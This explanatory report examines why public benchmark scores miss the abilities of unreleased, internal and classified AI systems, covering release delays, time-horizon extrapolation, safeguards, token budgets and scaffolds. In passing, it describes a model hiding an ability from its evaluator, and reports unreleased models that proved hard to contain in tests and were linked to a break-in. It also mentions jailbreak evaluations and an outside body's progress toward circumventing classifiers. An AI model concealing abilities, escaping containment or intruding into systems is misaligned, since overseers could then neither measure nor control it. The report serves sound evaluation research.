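# What public AI benchmarks miss about classified and proprietary systems, and how evaluators can report that limit

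## What public benchmarks measure and which systems they leave out

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A tester gives each task to a model and reports a score, usually the percentage of tasks it got right. Because every model faces the same tasks under the same rule, people can compare models from different companies and follow progress over the years. Public benchmark results are the scores that testers publish for models that outsiders can use. Companies and governments also have AI systems that are closed to outsiders, and many of those have no public score.

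Many kinds of organisation run benchmarks. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote draft guidance on them for model developers, organisations that deploy models, and independent evaluators. In its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST calls benchmarks a common measurement instrument that is useful when time, expertise or money is short, but warns that they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation. The research group Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single index of ability, which covered 168 models in mid-2026. Some of the scores come from Epoch's own tests and the rest from model developers and benchmark creators.

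To score a model independently, a tester must be able to send it tasks and read its answers. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, the tester can run the model on any suitable computer. Otherwise, the tester usually needs an API, an interface that lets their software send tasks to the developer's servers. NIST used APIs to access 22 leading models for a study of three popular benchmarks. Outsiders can't test a model without its weights, an API or at least a chat window. For example, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and gives it no index score.

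Even a sound benchmark score supports only narrow conclusions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, consider a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly. It should do about as well on other questions from the same set, but the score doesn't show how it would do against a real network, where they think it might do much better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, says by contrast that test results often seem to overstate a system's practical usefulness, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. A public score can therefore understate the best test performance of any existing system while overstating how useful the tested model is in practice.

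### Who can reach which systems

AI systems fall into five classes by access.

| Class | Who can use it | What an outsider can test |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | Anyone, through a product, an API or downloadable weights | The model itself |
| Restricted release | Partners or agencies that the developer selects | Nothing, except by agreement |
| Internal only | The developer's staff, sometimes with a few outside experts | Nothing, except by invitation |
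| Government version on a classified network | Officials with clearance | Nothing |
| Private product built on a known model | The company that built it and its customers | The underlying model, but not always the product |

A developer can publish benchmark scores for a model that nobody outside the company can run. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic gave detailed benchmark results for its Mythos model before releasing it. Such results reduce what outsiders don't know about unreleased models, but outsiders have to trust them until they get access.

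The private product is the easiest of the five to overlook, because its underlying model may already have a public score. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, a theoretical paper on the limits of evaluation, Mahran (2026) distinguishes between testing the bare model and testing the deployed system, which also includes standing instructions, tools and a scaffold (the software that lets the model work through a task in many steps). A company that connects a public model to its own databases has built a new system, which the public score does not measure.

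Outsiders can say least about classified systems. For example, Barnett and Thiergart ask how much a hostile state could do with an AI model, but the answer is secret, and public information supports only limited guesses.

There is better evidence that some internal models are strong. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 while holding back another model that had reached gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition. Acharya and Delaney, in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, cite this as one case of a growing practice. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The report draws on more than two dozen anonymous sources, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement, so it is much better evidence that a gap exists than of how large it is.

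### Unreleased models and internal deployment

Writers on AI policy define the internal deployment of these hidden systems differently. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) keeps that condition and stresses that the system must already be doing useful work, which excludes tools still in development. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) collects some variants. Meta's definition covers models that only its own personnel can use, whereas *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (Acharya and Delaney) also allows access for a few external experts.

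Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model as one that does "privileged tasks" inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not customers can also use it. They reason that someone worried about a model that writes a company's training code wants to know how much freedom it has and who checks its work, and that these questions still matter after the model goes on sale. They prefer the term "unreleased models" for models that only, or almost only, the developer can access.

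The exclusive definition does have a point behind it. Kwon and Casper observe that a product on the market gives off signals, among them user complaints, press coverage and independent research, while a purely internal system gives off none. But that is a point about access, and "unreleased" already covers it. For the study of benchmarks the vocabulary of Charnock and colleagues is the more useful, because it keeps access apart from use:

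- An **unreleased model** exists and works, but is available only inside its developer or to a few outsiders by agreement.
- **Internal deployment** is a developer's use of a model for its own work, whether or not the model is also public.

A model can be unreleased, internally deployed, both or neither. Anthropic used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 internally before its release, so for a time the model was both. A newly trained model that nobody uses yet is unreleased but not internally deployed. A company that keeps using a model after launch has an internal deployment of a released model, perhaps with tools that customers don't get.

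The best model that exists may be hard to identify, even for the people who built it. Pistillo notes that Anthropic put several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 to provisional internal use during late-stage training. Kwon and Casper add that internal systems can change continuously, since no customer needs a stable version.

### How far a public score can fall short

A little notation makes the problem easier to handle. Write s(i, c) for the score of model i under test conditions c. The conditions include the prompts, the tools, the computing time and the number of attempts. Then define three quantities:

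- P is the highest score over released models, under the tester's conditions.
- B is the highest score over released models, each under its own strongest conditions.
- A is the highest score over all existing models, each under its own strongest conditions.

A public report gives P. Someone who wants to know how well AI can do on the test today is asking for A. The difference splits into two parts:

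A − P = (A − B) + (B − P)

The first part, A − B, comes from untested models. It cannot be negative, because the released models are among the existing ones. The second part, B − P, comes from testing models under weaker conditions, such as with missing tools or active safeguards. It cannot be negative either, because a model's strongest conditions are by definition at least as good as the tester's.

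In a hypothetical example, a released model scores 60 on a public benchmark but would score 70 with its best tools, and an unreleased model would score 85 with its own. The public score is therefore 25 points below the best existing performance. Ten of those points come from testing the released model without its best tools, and 15 come from leaving out the unreleased model.

This division depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the unreleased model would score 72 under the tester's plain conditions (another invented number). Switching models first then accounts for 12 of the 25 points, and improving the tools afterwards accounts for the other 13. Better tools help the stronger model more, and arithmetic can't settle whether the model or the tools should get credit for the extra gain.

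The published figure also includes measurement error, so it is P + e, where e can be positive or negative. If the tester in the example publishes 63 because some test questions had leaked into the model's training data, the apparent shortfall drops to 22. A faulty marking rule that rejects correct answers might produce a score of 57 and an apparent shortfall of 28. A large enough positive error could push the published score above the best hidden system's true score.

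Some of the error is due to chance. A model with a true success rate of 60% on 200 independent questions has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so two fair tests of it could easily differ by several points. Combining many benchmarks reduces this error only so far. In mid-2026 Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 on its index and Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, but the uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro alone ran from 158.4 to 170.3, so readers could not tell from those scores which of the two was the best released model.

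P also overstates what most published tests report, because it assumes that the tester picked the best released model. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models and, where they could, compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. Across 12,668 papers, the median shortfall was 10.45 points on Epoch's index, about a third more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

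That figure needs some care because most papers do not give their test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate them. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median paper still fell short, but by only 3.52 points, slightly less than the gap between GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. The estimated dates may inflate the larger number, or researchers who record their dates may also tend to use newer models.

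Gringras and Salahshoor attribute the shortfall to the use of older models, the use of cheaper versions when a stronger one from the same family was available, and test settings that the papers don't state. They measure the shortfall against the best public model, so their figures exclude the further gap between that model and unreleased ones.

### Why a success counts for more than a failure

If a model completes a task, at least one existing system can do it. The model's score is therefore a lower bound on how well the best existing system can do on that test. To show that no existing system can do a task, someone would have to rule out every model under every set of conditions, but public testers have access to only some models.

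Barnett and Thiergart write that a success shows a model can do a task, but a failure may only mean that the tester did not find the right way to ask. Their best example shows how badly a score can understate the abilities of even a public model. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited just 5% of the flaws of one common type. When a project called Naptime gave the same model a new scaffold, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

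They allow a partial exception for a tester who only wants to know whether people could misuse a given model. This tester does not need to find the model's limit, only to be better than the likely attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities, for instance by working with a version that has no safety training. If thorough testing under those conditions draws out no dangerous abilities, that is real evidence about that model, but not about a different model that the developer has kept back.

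Mahran calls the idea that test results give only a lower bound on a model's abilities "a commonplace of AI evaluation", and adds a further reason for it that concerns the evaluator. Suppose a model can distinguish every pair of inputs that its evaluator can, and some that the evaluator cannot. If it also has accurate information about how the evaluator perceives inputs, it can answer as though it made no finer distinctions, and the evaluator will see no difference. Pressing the model harder does not help, but using an evaluator who can draw finer distinctions can. The proof covers only the ability to draw distinctions, which a task requires but which does not guarantee success. It shows that a model could hide an ability in this way, but does not establish how often any model does.

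The lower bound holds only if the success was measured correctly. If a model found the answer key, its score doesn't show that it can solve the problems. Any error in the score also carries over to the bound, so a published 63 that is three points too high supports a lower bound of 60. The bound applies only to the tasks in the test and may not hold for similar ones.

When the best released model fails a test, that is weaker evidence about unreleased models than it looks. If evaluators knew that the unreleased models were only slightly better, the failure would suggest that those models would fail too, but the test does not measure how much better they are.

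Successes, however, can become public without public access to the model. Mills reports that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Other people can check a proof without using the system that found it. The proof therefore raised the known lower bound on AI's mathematical ability above anything a public benchmark had recorded, but it did not show outsiders how many other problems the same model had tried and failed to solve.

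## How the delay before release turns into a gap in ability

Developers have their new models before the public does. Their lead in ability depends on how long they wait before release and how fast models improve in the meantime. There is much better evidence on the pace of improvement than on the length of the wait.

### From first internal use to release

The delay begins when a developer's own staff start to use a model. That can happen before training ends, as it did with snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6. The delay then includes the rest of the training, while the model is still improving, so counting from the first snapshot overstates how long the developer held back the finished model.

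Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities, tests and risks, records the early steps fairly fully. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very strong, so Anthropic spent 24 hours checking that it was unlikely to damage the company's own infrastructure before making it widely available to staff. Anthropic had never done this with an earlier model. The check delayed internal use but not release, so if anything it shortened the gap between them by a day. Staff got the first early version on 24 February 2026.

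Testing adds weeks to the delay before release. Anthropic ran its own tests and gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, to look for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and weapons. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, explains on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the computing for one such test would take about a day if nothing went wrong. In practice METR needs at least one to two weeks, because the software breaks, some tasks need repair, and people have to check whether the model cheated. With an unreleased model, METR must also set up access controls and work out the quirks of an unfamiliar API.

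Safeguards can take longer than testing. Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic decided against a general release. On 7 April, Anthropic gave the model to selected partners that maintain important software, and said that what it learned would inform the safeguards on later models. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, it made a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, generally available. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 has new classifiers, programs that detect requests in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology. But Fable 5 was also a newly trained model, so the nine weeks don't show exactly how long the safeguards took.

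Some of the remaining work has little to do with safety. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, mentions user interfaces, secure hosting with cloud partners, communications and legal work. Developers also give a model extra training in skills that customers want but AI researchers hardly need, such as designing slides. Patel doesn't say how long these jobs take. Many of them can run alongside the safety tests, so adding up the time for each step would overstate the total delay.

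Readers of public benchmarks may wait even longer, because a model's score may appear well after its release. METR publishes a figure only once a model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in, and it doesn't promise to test every model. In mid-2026, its page listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a figure.

### Dated cases

The earliest case in the table below is GPT-4. According to OpenAI's system card, cited by Pistillo, the model was available inside the company for six months before its release in 2023. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, add that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work on the model.

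For OpenAI's mathematics-olympiad model, the only evidence about the release delay is statements of intent. In July 2025 the company announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42. In the announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced, OpenAI's Alexander Wei wrote that the company did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that another OpenAI researcher, Jerry Tworek, thought a public release was possible by the end of the year. A release at the end of December would have meant a delay of a little over five months from the announcement, and more from the day staff first used the model. Tworek also said that the model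 had received very little olympiad-specific work. It was therefore a general model ahead of the public ones, not a separate tool for competition problems.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached partners 42 days after staff first used it and never had a general release. Fable 5 reached the public 105 days after that first internal use. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as having the same weights as Mythos 5, its most capable model at the time, with added safeguards. In most areas, 105 days is therefore a fair estimate of how long the public waited for a model at least as good as Mythos Preview. In cybersecurity, the wait continued after 9 June because Fable 5's safeguards pass requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

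The delay before release can't be calculated for the research version of Claude behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The model was still unreleased when Mills wrote about it on 24 November 2026. It must have existed by the day the proof came out, but staff might have been using it for a week or for half a year by then. Mills also reports that unreleased models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Again, we know only that those models existed by the date of the break-in.

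| Model | Start of the delay | End of the delay | Length | Documented or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | First internal availability | Public release, 2023 | 6 months | Documented by OpenAI |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | Announcement, July 2025 | Possible release by end of 2025 | About 5 months or more | Inferred from staff statements |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, 24 February 2026 | Restricted release, 7 April 2026 | 42 days | Documented by Anthropic |
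| Claude Fable 5, as the public counterpart of Mythos Preview | Internal use of Mythos Preview, 24 February 2026 | Public release, 9 June 2026 | 105 days | Dates documented, match between the models inferred |
| Research version of Claude | Unknown, before the proof in November 2026 | Still unreleased on 24 November 2026 | Unknown | Existence reported, length not inferable |

These are also the cases that companies chose to disclose or that became news. The table would omit a model that a developer used quietly for two weeks or for a year, so it can't show a typical delay.

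### From months of delay to hours of work

To turn a delay into a difference in ability, one needs a scale on which ability grows at a steady rate. METR's time horizon is the usual choice. METR has skilled people complete a set of mostly software tasks and records how long each task takes them. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the curve for a task that takes people a time t is

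probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is one half. A model with a time horizon of two hours therefore succeeds in about half of its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model is usually several times faster than the person.

If the time horizon doubles every D months, then after L months it has grown by a factor of

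2^(L/D)

If an unreleased model is L months ahead of the public ones, its time horizon is longer by a factor of 2^(L/d), where d is the doubling time in months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 20 November 2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and reports that the highest time horizon of any public model is 27 hours. A three-month delay is 0.83 doublings, so the unreleased model's time horizon would be 1.8 times as long, or about 48 hours. In eight-hour working days, that would be an increase from about three and a half days to six.

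METR's older estimate, which covers models from 2019 to 2025, was a doubling time of about seven months. The next table applies both rates to the same 27-hour starting point.

| Delay | Ratio, doubling every 3.6 months | Implied time horizon | Ratio, doubling every 7 months | Implied time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 1.1 | 31 hours | 1.1 | 29 hours |
| 6 weeks | 1.3 | 35 hours | 1.1 | 31 hours |
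| 3 months | 1.8 | 48 hours | 1.3 | 36 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 86 hours | 1.8 | 49 hours |

At the newer rate, three months of delay produce about the same gap in ability as six months did at the older rate. GPT-4's six-month delay, at the older rate, corresponds to a ratio of 1.8. The delay between the first use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5 was 105 days, more than 40% shorter, but at the newer rate it corresponds to a ratio of 1.9, so the gap was, if anything, slightly larger.

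All of this assumes that the best unreleased model today is as good as the best public model will be once the delay has passed. If the developer keeps training the model until release, staff today are using a weaker version than the public will get, and the ratio comes out too high. If the developer never releases the full model, the ratio comes out too low. One researcher told Field and colleagues that companies would keep their largest models and sell cheaper ones trained on the large models' outputs. The public would then always have a weaker model, even with no delay.

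The public trend can also misrepresent the pace inside a company, because METR plots each model by its release date. If the delay grows by r months every month, public models advance more slowly than unreleased ones, and the internal doubling time is D × (1 − r). For example, if the delay grew by one month every five months (an invented rate), r would be 0.2, and a public doubling time of 3.6 months would mean an internal one of 2.9 months. A three-month delay would then give a ratio of 2.1 instead of 1.8. If the delay shrinks, public progress looks faster than internal progress.

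### How much weight the hours can bear

METR cautions that the people it times are skilled but new to the task, so someone who knows the project would often be faster. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR reports that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test does. It expects time horizons across all kinds of paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A 48-hour time horizon would not mean that a model could take over a week of somebody's job.

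Long time horizons are also the hardest to measure. METR's earlier set of about 230 tasks had none longer than 30 hours. On 8 May 2026, when it added its figure for an early version of Mythos Preview, METR also added a warning that any reading above 16 hours was unreliable. In March, METR had found that the choice of tasks alone often shifted its estimates by a factor of two in either direction. The best model then, Claude Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of 12 hours on the full set and just over 7 hours without the tasks METR had made public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspected that the drop mostly reflected how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

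The November update added much longer tasks, so its 27-hour figure is more reliable than one from the old set would have been. But the figures of 48 and 86 hours are extrapolated from it, and no one has published a measurement of an unreleased model that would confirm them.

The ratio is more reliable than the estimates in hours. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the three-month case, a 10% change in the doubling time moves the ratio only between 1.7 and 1.9, while an error of 2.3 in the time horizon would turn 48 hours into anything from 21 to 110. ErnestScribbler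 notes that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that could still affect the doubling time and that can't be tested with METR's published data.

Increasing a time horizon by the same factor also doesn't necessarily mean the same increase in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relationship was close to linear. This gives some support to treating a doubling from 27 hours as a real increase in ability, but the analysis can't establish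 whether the pattern holds for tasks longer than those in the data.

It is unclear how general the faster pace is. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures that rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can therefore train models by trial and error. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR's November update is consistent with that warning. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on hard-to-score tasks too. For such tasks, the seven-month column may still be the better guide, or neither column may be a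 good one.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) challenges extrapolations of METR's figures by comparing them with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Naam's comparison uses time horizons that forecasters derived from other benchmarks, so part of the mismatch may come from that conversion rather than from METR's tests. Even so, the mismatch is a good reason to treat the 48 hours as a prediction about benchmark tasks. A three-month lead may speed up a company's own research by much less than a factor of 1.8.

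### Whether the gap is growing

The anonymous employees and other insiders who told Mills that unreleased models are "far more powerful" also said the models stay unreleased because the companies found them difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that it had delayed the start of one recent model's training to improve security.

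Of these two kinds of caution, only a longer wait before release widens the gap, because the developer already has the model during that time. Starting training later delays the developer and the public equally. So evidence that companies are becoming more careful is not always evidence that the public is falling further behind.

Patel expects the gap to widen for two reasons. First, the same delay produces a larger gap in ability when progress is faster, and METR's figures support this for checkable tasks. Second, Patel expects the delay itself to grow. Preparing a release takes effort that a company could spend on research, and Patel thinks that a company close to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would expect more long-term revenue from getting there first than from selling its current models. Each release might also provoke the public and the government if it visibly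 threatened another group of jobs, whereas unreleased progress would attract less attention. Patel makes this argument in support of a rule that would tie internal use to public release.

Many researchers had similar expectations a year earlier. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, including 11 current or former employees of leading AI companies. They asked whether companies would publicly release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on things like company culture or government action. Seventeen of the 25 expected advanced coding and research abilities to be increasingly reserved for companies and governments.

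The reasons interviewees gave were mostly commercial. Twelve mentioned the advantage a released model would give competitors, and ten pointed to limited computing power, since chips serving customers can't also run experiments. One suggested $100,000 of computing might do the work of $1,000,000 in AI researchers' salaries. Six mentioned security, including the risk that others would copy a released model's abilities.

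The sample is small and may not be typical. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, ten of whom they found through personal networks and recommendations. They used an AI model to sort the answers into categories. The interviews show that informed people found internal-only use plausible and had thought about why, but they are weak evidence of how many researchers hold that view and weaker evidence of what companies will do.

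The main argument against expecting secrecy, which ten interviewees also gave, is that developers depend on investors who want to see growing revenue. A startup founder in the study thought that researchers overestimate the chance of secrecy because they think about superintelligence while their employers have to raise another $20 billion every year. Holding a model back also costs a company revenue when a rival is selling a similar one. Seven interviewees thought that the government would step in if companies kept such models to themselves.

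The underlying disagreement between Patel and the founder is about how quickly a research lead produces better models. If a few months' lead produces a much better model, and that model produces another, then customers' money matters less with each round. If progress is slower, a company that stops selling its best models will run short of the money it needs to train the next ones. The record up to mid-2026 fits the founder's view somewhat better. Anthropic judged one model too dangerous for general release but was selling a comparable one within 105 days. But that was before the debates Mills describes, and a single case can't rule out a change of policy.

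Another estimate puts the lead at only a few weeks. It comes from a chart in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that plots public and unreleased Claude models on an index of general ability. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) noticed that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. The index was rising by 29 points a year, so the difference equals about three weeks of progress. By the lag formula, the unreleased models' time horizon would be only about 1.1 times as long as the public models'.

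The three-week lead and the "far more powerful" claim may concern different models, which would explain why they are hard to reconcile. dprkay assumes each pair are versions of the same underlying model, so the comparison is little help in judging a new generation that has no public version yet. The gap is also smallest just after a major release, when the public has nearly everything the developer has, and it grows until the next one. Two careful observers could therefore correctly report leads of three weeks and several months at the same company in the same year.

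## Why a released model can do more than its public scores show

Releasing a model doesn't give the public access to everything it can do. Active safeguards, too little computing time and poor tools all increase B − P, the part of the shortfall that comes from test conditions.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Evaluators can improve the prompts and tools, allow more computing time, train the model further, or have experts guide it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do. So nobody can measure B exactly, but evaluators can measure how much a score rises when they change one condition.

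### Safeguards in Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A benchmark gives the same score to a model that refuses a task as to one that can't do it. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, show this effect. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers would get Mythos 5. Comparing Fable 5 with the earlier Mythos Preview would mix a change of model with a change of safeguards.

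The two versions differ in their classifiers. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, Fable 5's classifiers cover not only cybersecurity and biology but also chemistry and distillation, meaning the use of Claude's answers to train a rival model. Whenever they hand a request to Opus 4.8, the user gets a notice. Anthropic described three versions at launch:

| Version | Who can use it | Cybersecurity requests | Biology and chemistry requests |
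|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Anyone | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers most of them |
| Mythos 5 for cyber defence | Selected partners | The full model answers | Anthropic mentions no change from Fable 5 |
| Biology version, planned at launch | Selected researchers | Opus 4.8 answers | The full model answers |

Anthropic calls the biology version Fable 5 in one passage and Mythos 5 in another. Anyone reading a score for these models needs to know which safeguards were active during the test, and may not be able to tell from the name.

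For most work, the safeguards make little difference. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no handover to Opus 4.8, and the company says Fable 5 performs "effectively the same" as Mythos 5 in those sessions. If that is right, a public programming score for Fable 5 is also a good estimate for Mythos 5.

Anthropic ran cyber evaluations with Fable 5 set to block risky requests instead of handing them over to Opus 4.8, and the model made no progress. The same weights can therefore produce three different scores on a cyber test: zero when risky requests are blocked, roughly Opus 4.8's score when they are handed over, and the full model's score when the safeguards are lifted. Only the last measures what the model can do. Anthropic did not try to get around the safeguards in these evaluations. In a separate brief test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government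 body that tests leading models, made some progress towards a general method of doing so.

The loss on a mixed benchmark depends on how many questions trigger the classifiers. Suppose a share q of the questions does, and that the full model would get a fraction m of those right while the weaker model gets f. The handover then lowers the score by

q × (m − f)

In an invented example, the classifiers hand 10% of a benchmark's questions to a fallback model, which answers 50% of them correctly when the main model would have answered 80%. The public score falls by 3 points. If those questions are blocked instead, none are answered correctly and the score falls by 8 points. On a test of only biology questions, the share handed over could be close to 100%, even though fewer than 5% of ordinary sessions trigger a handover. Anthropic says that it tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they sometimes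 catch harmless requests, so a model can lose points on a benchmark that contains nothing dangerous.

Other developers train the model itself to refuse. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A public tester who compared the two on hacking tasks might therefore mistake Astra's higher refusal rate for lower ability. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk, so two testers could get different scores from the same model.

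### Computing time

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model may use on each task, and a model that reaches the cap fails the task even if it was making progress.

A higher token cap can greatly increase a model's measured capability. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks, at an 80% success rate, was about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. That increase is 2.8 doublings. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller cap, that such time horizons doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, raising the cap was equivalent to about 13 months of progress, far more than the 105 days between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5.

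A low token cap reduces scores most on long tasks because they need more tokens. Across AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a small company network, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

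A score that is still rising when testing stops is only a lower bound on what the model can do. In research from March 2026, AISI found that every doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate on cyber tasks. Each further gain of that size therefore takes about twice as many extra tokens as the one before. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports the same pattern for seven models on two simulated networks, with no sign of a plateau. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model, tested in April 2026, was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens.

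Outside cybersecurity, the gain varies much more. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. The table shows the average gain over the score at the usual budget, or at the largest published budget where these vary.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
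|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Programming | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is rough because the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. The gains in programming are small partly because the usual budgets are already generous. Some published tests of SWE-Bench Pro stop at about half a million tokens, and AISI says that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improves performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench is an exception, since the models gained almost nothing from a budget more than 600 times the usual size. AISI thinks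 extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

Some of these gains would also be hard to reproduce in practice. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers to each question and counted the question as solved if any answer was correct. In half of the runs, the model learned after each attempt whether it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. A researcher with an unsolved question has no answer key, so the lower figure is the better guide, though it also counts correct answers that the model later abandoned. A programmer can get feedback on each attempt if tests show whether the code works.

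Low caps can also make progress look slower than it is. For models released in the year before its study, AISI found that the trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper with the 50-million cap than with the 2.5-million one. Newer models make better use of a large budget, so a tester who keeps the same small cap will miss a growing part of what they can do. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported AISI's warning that the most informative tests may be expensive.

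### Scaffolds

A scaffold can also limit a score, for instance if it doesn't let the model run code or keep notes. The most dramatic example is GPT-4 Turbo's improvement with the Naptime scaffold, but that result is more than two years old, and later evidence is mixed.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, to compare the best model in a minimal scaffold with the best model in the best scaffold that outsiders had built. The gap was largest in late 2024, when better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. In AISI's later tests, which covered models released up to October 2025, the gap was narrowing. Newer models may need less help from scaffolds, but AISI warns that SWE-bench may have become too easy to show the difference, or that scaffold builders may not yet have caught up with the newest models.

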